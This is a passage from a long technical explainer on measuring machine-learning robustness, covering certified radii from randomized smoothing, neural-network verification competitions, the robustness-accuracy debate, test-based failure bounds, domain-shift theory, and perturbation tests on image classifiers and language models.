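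Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability pA, and to each other class with probability at most pB. If x moves by a distance r, the noisy copies move with it, and some may enter regions where f gives a different answer. Nobody knows where those regions are, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement consistent with pA.

For class A, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with A on the side that the cloud is leaving. Since A has probability pA before the move, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. After the move, the boundary is closer by r, and A's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the probability of any other class can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A is still the most common answer as long as

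Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives r < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two normal values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This radius is the straight-line distance between images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, it allows a change of 163 in one value, or of 16 in each of 100 values. If all 150,528 color values of a 224-by-224 image change equally, each can change by less than half a brightness level. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can easily produce a larger change than the radius allows.

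Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from pA and pB alone, because for any larger perturbation some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f, which is one reason to attempt proofs based on a known mechanism.

They applied the method to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each radius they chose the noise level that gave the best certified accuracy, the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certificate at that radius.

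| Noise level σ | Radius | Ordinary accuracy of g | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certificates but also hides detail that the classifier needs, so ordinary accuracy falls.

The certificate covers only g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f for its speed has no guarantee. The certificate also doesn't show that A is the right answer. The hypothetical classifier that reads a hospital marker would get a large certified radius at both hospitals, because noise rarely changes its answer and so pA is close to 1. A certified accuracy of 49% accounts for correctness, but only on labeled test images, and it carries over to new images only if they come from the same source.

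Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it from samples and accept a small chance that a certificate is wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts that chance below 0.1% in typical use but considers this too high for security-critical systems. It also reports that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast and higher certified accuracy. Its method approximates the network near the input with a linear function, so it uses information about f that the original method ignores.

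LipNeXt avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If no class's score can change by more than L times the distance the input moves, and the top score leads the next by m, then over a distance of m/(2L) the top score can fall by at most m/2 and any other can rise by at most m/2. The top class therefore stays the same for any smaller move. Such certificates are deterministic, and LipNeXt extends them to models with billions of parameters. They require a network whose L is known and small, so they are of little use for a typical network that is already trained.

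### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification aims to prove that a given network satisfies a property for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates it. Most leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer, then divide the region into smaller cases if the bounds are too loose.

For example, suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1, has two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs their sum. Each unit's value is between 0 and 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive. A verifier can prove this tighter bound by splitting the input range at x = 0, since one unit is always zero in each half. In a large network, each such split can double the number of cases, which is why verification takes so long.

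The field's annual competition gives a good idea of what its tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The increase is not a clean measure of progress, because in 2026 the participants voted on what the main track included.

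The problems are mostly small. One well-known set uses networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters but appears in only 18 problems. One set about indoor robots requires a proof that an image classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

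Verifiers also have difficulty with networks trained to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network had 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, so nobody knows whether the network's answers for those images are stable. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.2% ordinary and 35.5% certified accuracy.

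For language, the competition mainly tests networks that classify sentences as safe or unsafe for a chatbot to handle in a certain way. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword the sentence several times, draw the smallest box that contains all the lists, and use the verifier to try to prove that a network of about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. The box could also miss new rewordings or include sentences with a different meaning, for which the same answer would be wrong.

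*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next word when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. The method uses approximations and multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. At a change of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples with a factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2. The larger factor produced no false certificates in 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model. But the researchers chose it by experiment, so these results are closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof. They also concern small numerical changes, which are different from a user rewording a question.

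Verification programs can contain errors too. The 2026 competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For this reason, they would eventually like each tool to produce a proof that an independent program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their calculations, so a result very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

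### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The certified networks above had much lower ordinary accuracy than the best uncertified ones. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the two conflict for some data. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak ones, which are only slightly related to it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and independent random noise of standard deviation 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87%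 of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses the mean is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. In this example, a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by using the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to the attack.

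Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and prove that such data always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to r. The classifier picks the nearest class, and an input moved by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. A tie is possible only when the input moves by exactly r.

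They measured the separation in four image datasets as the smallest distance between images with different labels, where distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.212, while researchers usually test changes of up to 0.031. The other datasets were also separated by at least three times the usual change, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images. Tsipras and colleagues' data are not separated at all, because the weak features can take any value in either class. Their proof also requires changes as large as the distance between the class averages.

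Both theorems are correct, but they assume different things about the data. Yang and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for small changes to standard photographs. But their theorem shows only that a good classifier exists. The classifier in their proof needs the distance from an input to every possible member of each class, and anyone who knew those distances would already have solved the task.

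Training a network to approach this ideal has proved hard. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of the original images and none of the attacked ones. A network trained on attacked images correctly classified 83.5% of the originals and 43.5% of the attacked ones. Its accuracy on its own training images was 16 percentage points higher without attacks and 50 points higher with them, so much of its error came from generalizing poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped in most cases. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised one robust network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% without attacks and from 54.4% to 62.4% with them. The ordinary network still reached 96.7% without attacks. The loss of accuracy on unattacked images therefore depends partly on training methods, but nobody in this exchange showed how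 to eliminate it.

Both sides also assume that an input keeps its original label after the change. In the invented example, an attacked input looks overwhelmingly like a member of the other class, and anyone who knew the data but not about the attack would assign it there. The assumption can also fail when the images in a dataset are well separated. In MNIST, training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem a perfect classifier exists for changes of up to about 0.37. Yet Tramèr and colleagues got people to see a different digit in 21% to 26% of their images with changes of at most 0.3. The altered images aren't in the dataset, so they don't affect its measured separation. The perfect classifier would still give these images their original digits, and people would say it was wrong.

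Forecasting provides a different kind of evidence for the trade-off. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 time-series forecasting models and found that those with higher accuracy on clean data tended to rank lower for robustness to data faults (rank correlation of −0.54). The third most accurate model ranked last. But the robustness ranking measures how much each model's performance declines relative to its own performance on clean data, so a model that starts out poor has less room to decline. Someone choosing a forecasting model would also want to know which one makes the smallest errors on faulty data.

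### What a clean test run bounds

Most developers have no certificate or proof, only a set of tests that the model passed. If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is approximately 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 passes and no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

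The rule is common in medicine, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. Even if testing found no failures, a service that answers a million questions a day could have a failure rate just under 0.1% and give almost a thousand wrong answers daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, its developers would need about three million tests without a failure.

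Those passes also have to be independent. A developer might take 100 scans, make 30 altered versions of each and count 3,000 tests. If the model tends to pass or fail all versions of a scan together, there are closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3%. The rule also doesn't apply if the developer fixes the model after each failure and repeats the same tests until it passes them all, because the developer has then used those tests to choose the model.

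*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no harm to ask how thorough the search for harm was. The same question applies to tests of a model. If the program that checks the answers misses half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures only show that the failure rate is below about 0.2%. If the program passes any answer that matches the model's answer to the unperturbed input, the bound applies to instability and not to error, and a constant classifier would pass all 3,000 tests.

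Finally, the bound applies to the model's average performance over the distribution that supplied the tests. The model could still always fail on a rare input, which an attacker could search for and use repeatedly. The bound also does not cover inputs from other distributions.

### Moving to a new distribution

Mathematicians can say something about a new distribution, but they need an assumption to do it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model trained on a source distribution S and used on a target distribution T. Let H be the family of rules that the training algorithm can choose from. For every rule h in H, they prove that

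error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ,

where d measures how different the inputs from S and T look to rules in H, and λ is the lowest total error, on S plus T, that any single rule in H achieves. (When developers estimate d from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

To calculate d, compare how often each pair of rules in H disagrees on S with how often it disagrees on T. The largest difference is ½d. To prove the bound, let h* be the rule in H with the lowest total error on S and T, and let λ be that total. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So h's error on T is at most its error on S plus ½d plus λ.

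The hypothetical marker classifier, a useful test of the bound, is wrong on 5% of scans at the original hospital and 50% at the second. Suppose that H also contains a rule based on the lungs that is wrong on 3% of scans at both hospitals, so λ is at most 0.06. The two rules then disagree on at most 8% of scans at the original hospital and at least 47% at the second, which makes ½d at least 0.39. A developer could measure this disagreement without any diagnoses from the second hospital. The bound is at least as high as the classifier's actual error, and most of it comes from ½d, which the developer can estimate.

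However, unlabeled scans show only that the rules disagree, not which of them has stopped working. To conclude that the marker is at fault, the developer has to assume that the lung rule still gives the right answers at the second hospital. λ involves the same assumption, because its definition includes the error on T, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers.

In the earlier case where every cat becomes a dog, the pictures are the same as before, so d is zero, and the model's error on the old labels is also zero. But any picture that a rule gets right under the old labels, it gets wrong under the new ones, and vice versa, so every rule's error rates under the two sets of labels add up to exactly 1. The bound correctly allows for an error of 100%, but all of it comes from λ, the one term that can't be estimated from unlabeled pictures.

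Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when people would want to reuse a model, for example because users mostly agree on what counts as spam. That expectation is often reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of the task, not from the bound. A developer with enough labeled examples from the new distribution could estimate λ, but could also use those examples to measure the model's error directly.

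Even with a small λ, the bound may be too loose to use. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a network identified an image's hospital system almost perfectly. If H contains an equally accurate rule and a rule that always gives the same answer, the two disagree on almost all images from one hospital and almost none from the other, so ½d is close to 1. The bound then guarantees only that the model's error at the new hospital is at most about 100%.

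## Controlled perturbation tests on classifiers

When a proof covers too small a region and a bound is too loose to be useful, a developer can still change some inputs on purpose and observe the outputs. The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights, but does need to know how the change should affect the right answer, which is often easier than knowing the right answer itself.

### Relations instead of answers

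Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, applied this idea to ordinary programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a large road network. Confirming that no shorter route exists is hard, but a tester can run the program again from the destination to the start. If every road runs both ways, the two distances must be equal, and a difference reveals a fault. The tester can also pick a stop on the route and run the program from the start to the stop and from the stop to the destination. Those two distances must add up to the original total. Testers now call a known relationship like these between outputs a metamorphic relation.

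Another of their examples shows how a correct answer can hide a faulty procedure. A program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, but a mistake in one line makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. It finds 25, but when the tester asks for the neighboring entries, 18 and 40, it reports that neither is in the list.

A program can satisfy a relation and still give wrong answers. For example, a route program that returned zero for every distance would pass both road tests.

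Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the method to models that classify text. Their procedure, CheckList, has three types of test:

- an invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, and counts a failure if the predicted sentiment changes;
- a directional test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame.", and counts a failure if the predicted sentiment becomes more positive;
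- a minimum functionality test uses simple new sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."

The first two types need no labels, so a tester can run them on any collection of real tweets. The researchers ignored changes smaller than 0.1 in the model's predicted probability or score. In November 2019 they tested three commercial sentiment models, along with research models trained on movie reviews, including RoBERTa.

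| Test (share of failures) | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighboring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Negate a negative opinion at the end of the sentence | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |

Microsoft's model was fairly stable, yet it misread every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Testers need to score stability and accuracy separately, because a single robustness score would have hidden this failure. Ordinary test data can hide such failures too. BERT, one of the research models, was right on 91.5% of the held-out movie reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end.

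Invariance tests also need to be paired with directional tests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. When they replaced a person's name in both questions, which should not change the answer, BERT failed 11.8% of the time. When they replaced the name in only one question, so that the two no longer matched, it failed 35.1% of the time. Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, call these two kinds of edit "must-hold" and "must-change". They point out that only a must-change edit can expose a model that ignores an altered condition and repeats a memorized answer. In their experiments on mathematical problems, though, must-change edits added little to the detection of wrong answers.

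*From Principles to Practice* reports a directional test in which a satellite-image model violated an expected relation to a standard vegetation index in 47.2% of 5,000 altered pairs, although its overall accuracy was strong. The developers then applied a hard constraint to the model's output. This made the system as a whole satisfy the relation, but passing the test was no longer evidence of what the model had learned.

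### Checking the assumed answer

Each of these tests assumes something about the true answer, and that assumption can be wrong. Jung and Chang double a number in a mathematical problem and expect the answer to change. Their program does not check whether the calculation uses that number, so some of the violations it counts may be correct answers. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of five levels of image corruption because the damage often hides the object. If a model kept giving the original label when the object was hidden, it would be stable, but its answer could not be based on seeing the object.

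When a row in a table of numbers is changed, nobody can tell by looking whether its label is still correct. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who worked in model risk management at Wells Fargo, address this problem for banks in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (2024). They keep the changes small and the changed rows plausible.

For each numeric variable j, they add noise

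Δxⱼ = b·σⱼ·εⱼ,

where σⱼ is the variable's standard deviation, b is a budget such as 5%, and the random numbers εⱼ have the same correlations as the original variables. A customer's bills for neighboring months therefore tend to rise or fall together. A second version adds less noise where customers are close together and more where they are sparse. To measure stability, the researchers make 100 altered copies of each customer, take the root mean square of the changes in the prediction, and average this over all customers.

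The method was tested on data on credit card customers in Taiwan, some of whom had defaulted. The models were a linear model, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table shows the results with 5% noise added to the numeric variables.

| Model | AUC on unaltered test data | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 |
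| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 |

The most stable model was the least accurate, while the boosted trees were the most accurate but the least stable. The boosted trees still had the highest AUC on the altered data, and the researchers preferred them. This AUC comparison assumes that a customer with a slightly larger bill would have had the same outcome, which is plausible for small changes but impossible to check.

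The ranking also depended on which variables they changed. When they changed only sex, education and marital status, the boosted trees became the most stable and the neural network, which relied more on those variables, became the least stable. There is no natural distance between such categories, so they measured it by the difference in average default rates. A university education then counts as closer to high school (23.5% and 25.6% defaulted) than to graduate school (19.7%). Switching between categories with similar default rates makes it more likely that the right answer stays the same. But someone who wants to know whether marital status affects a decision has to change that variable regardless of the default rates.

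Prakash R and colleagues warn against treating all sensitivity as a fault. A model is probably too simple if its predictions barely change when important variables change a lot, and a steep change in the prediction may reflect a real threshold in the data. They therefore check whether the prediction moves steadily in one direction or jumps up and down as a variable changes. The boosted trees' predictions jumped up and down as the size of the latest bill changed, which is harder to explain as a real pattern.

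### Changes chosen to cause errors

Adding random noise tests a model against typical changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues instead used a computer to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In every network they studied, they always found a change that kept the image close to the original. For one network trained on handwritten digits, changes found this way reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.

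These adversarial examples also caused errors in networks that were not used to find them. Examples built against one network caused another with smaller layers to misclassify 20.3% of images. Stronger random noise caused no errors, so the networks had some weakness in common.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why chosen changes do much more damage than random ones. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the total changes by εmn. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random and all weights have size m, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about εm√n. The attack therefore moves the total about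 √n times as far as random changes do, which is 28 times for a digit of 784 pixels and about 388 times for a photograph of 150,528 color values.

Neural networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. They changed each pixel by ε in whichever direction increased the network's error. With ε = 0.25, one digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After training on such images, a network of the same kind got 17.9% wrong. As a control, they trained others with random noise of the same maximum size, which gave almost no protection against the attack: these networks still got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the type of noise.

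They assumed that changes of 0.25 would not change the correct answer, since people could still read the digits. That is reasonable for this attack, but Tramèr and colleagues later altered images by at most 0.3 per pixel, and people saw different digits in some of them.

### Common corruptions

An attack shows the worst that can happen within a chosen limit, but most camera images are not attacked. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested ordinary image damage. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

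They scored each network against AlexNet, a 2012 network. For each corruption, they added up the network's error rates at the five levels and divided by AlexNet's total. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a more accurate network, scored 76.7%. On clean photographs its error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so it lost part of its advantage on corrupted images. Measured by how much each network's error rose above its own clean level, robustness had barely changed, or had even declined slightly. As with the forecasting models in *TS-Fault*, this relative measure favors a model that starts out poor.

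A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures only stability. In one test, a photograph shifts sideways one pixel at a time over more than 30 frames, and the score counts how often the predicted label changes between consecutive frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this score and the corruption score measured different properties.

Corruption still reduced the accuracy of models tested in 2026. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using 49 kinds of corruption. The best mean corruption error was 62.9% on MMBench, a broad set of questions, and 85.0% on MMMU-Pro, a harder set based on college subjects. These percentages use a different reference model, so they don't measure progress since ResNet-50. The benchmark also measures each model's loss relative to how much the image had helped it. Without that correction,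 a model that answered from the wording of the questions alone would look robust, because corrupting the image would not change its answers.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Ordinary edits to an image, such as compression or a change in brightness, altered these numbers enough that the researchers judged the models generally non-robust. The models' robustness scores also helped predict how much accuracy those programs would lose.

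*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that many systems still build on, classified 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly. A method that adapts the model during use raised this to 26.3%. None of these results shows what the strongest current systems can do. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so higher accuracy alone would not show that a system is robust.

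### Features that predict the label and still break

Goodfellow and colleagues compared vulnerable networks to a Potemkin village because they look convincing on ordinary data but are fake elsewhere. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that much of what these networks learn is genuine.

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function g that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that E[y·g(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image, so that E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] > 0. Useful but non-robust features, such as the 10,000 weak features in the earlier example, meet only the first condition. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy,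 so it does not discourage a model from using them.

To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs very slightly until an ordinary network gave each one a wrong label. They then replaced the correct labels with these wrong ones. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat", and the whole collection would look mislabeled to a person. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

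"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training a new network on CIFAR-10 photographs that had been slightly altered to make an existing classifier predict a wrong label, and then relabeled to match. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. A small part of this may have come from visible features that the alterations had strengthened. In a stricter version, all photographs of a given class received the same wrong label. Visible features then pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would have done badly on the unaltered photographs. The new network still scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The tiny changes must have carried information that also predicts the labels of unaltered images.

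This experiment does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use predictive features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause: superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate dimensions for, so the features overlap.

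Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a real regularity that predicts the labels of new images from the same source but fails when someone changes the pixels by an amount no person would notice. A failed attack test is therefore weak evidence that a model will be inaccurate in ordinary use. The hospital marker from the earlier example is nearly the opposite, because it is stable under noise but useless at the second hospital.

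### Signal, noise or artifact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether people should rely on such features and connects them to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterward. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, so why do people expect emeralds to be green after that date? W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this does not show that other regularities, including ones people can't see, are less dependable.

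Buckner also thinks predictive success alone is not enough. Besides signal and noise, there are artifacts, which carry information but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare helps to locate the sun in a photograph, but its shape depends on the lens. During a stay in Germany, Buckner regularly got a visual migraine from flickering sunlight when he cycled through one forest. The jagged pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not part of the forest.

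To tell whether a feature is real or an artifact of the method, he suggests finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether the feature appears under very different methods, and intervening on it. If changing a pattern that a network had found in a protein made the protein fold differently, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real, because removing an artifact would not affect the protein.

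The second suggestion has the same limitation that weakened the checks on the face classifier. Adversarial examples transfer between different networks, which suggests that the features are not quirks of one design, but they could still be quirks of shared data. Intervening on the thing in the world is the stronger check, but it requires access to that thing, whereas a perturbation test changes only the input.

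Buckner adds that whether something is an artifact depends on the purpose at hand, since a film director may want lens flares. However, he takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, while Ilyas and colleagues formally define it only by whether an allowed change can reverse the feature's relation to the label. If the allowed changes included painting out a dog's ears, even the ears might count as non-robust.

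### Changes missing from the test

A perturbation test has an advantage over a comparison between two hospitals because it is an experiment in which the tester changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. If a deterministic classifier then gives a different answer, the change caused it. Changing only one thing takes care, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted images in a compressed format, so each of their noise tests is also a mild test of compression.

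The causal result applies only to the changes that somebody chose to test. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for leaving out rotated, shifted and partly covered objects. Robustness to one change often doesn't carry over even to a similar one. Hendrycks and Dietterich review earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle others. *AR2* (2025) repaired networks for one corruption at a time and examined the effects across corruptions. Robustness held steady or improved in 138 of 210 cases and got worse in the other 72.

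The list of changes also depends on who writes it. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to write tests for a model. On average, those without guidance covered 3.2 types of language ability and found 2.2 significant bugs, while those given CheckList's list of abilities and templates covered 7.8 and found 6.2. Both groups tested the same model, so if the first group had found no bugs, that would partly have reflected what they hadn't thought to test. Even the Microsoft team, which had tested its sentiment model extensively and sold it to customers, found many previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours.

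Even a complete list of corruptions would not give the model's reliability, because that depends on how often each one occurs in use. ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruptions equally. In the 2026 results for CLIP, accuracy was 55.0% on images with altered brightness and 13.0% on images with Gaussian noise. If 90% of a user's images had altered brightness and 10% had Gaussian noise, at the benchmark's severities, CLIP would be right about 51% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would be right about 17% of the time. A corruption missing from the benchmark has zero weight, even if the user's camera often produces it.

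## Controlled perturbation tests on language models and agents

A language model accepts almost any text, so a tester can reword a question, change its facts or add an instruction that contradicts it. If the model is an agent, meaning that it uses tools to carry out tasks, the tester can also make the tools fail. Much of this testing starts from school mathematics problems, because the tester can change the numbers and recompute the right answer.

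### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Perturbation tests of mathematical reasoning usually take their problems from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and filling each with new names and numbers to make 50 versions. Some models' accuracy differed by up to 15% between the original problems and the new versions. Adding one clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, the added clause was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

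Changing names and numbers has much less effect on later models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the original problems to 96.6% on the changed ones. Letting the model write and run code did not reduce this 1.3-point drop. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when the model wrote one program and by 1.4 when it worked in coded steps.

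### Seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems

Adding an irrelevant clause also does less damage than it once did. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at five levels each, to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. A language model wrote 5,673 changed problems, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks of their numbers and meaning. Six kinds of change should not change the answer. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to say that it can't be answered.

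The table shows the share of correct answers, with more weight on problems whose text changed more. Golsefid calls this score "stability", but it is a form of robust accuracy because it counts correct answers.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
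| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout and formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding with inessential detail | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Made unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

The first five kinds of change barely affect the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant sentences seriously affect only GPT-4o mini, and misspellings seriously affect only Phi-4-mini, a small model that runs on a local computer. The models and prompts differ from those of 2024, so the numbers cannot be compared directly with the 65% drop, but the weakness behind that drop is clearly not a general feature of language models.

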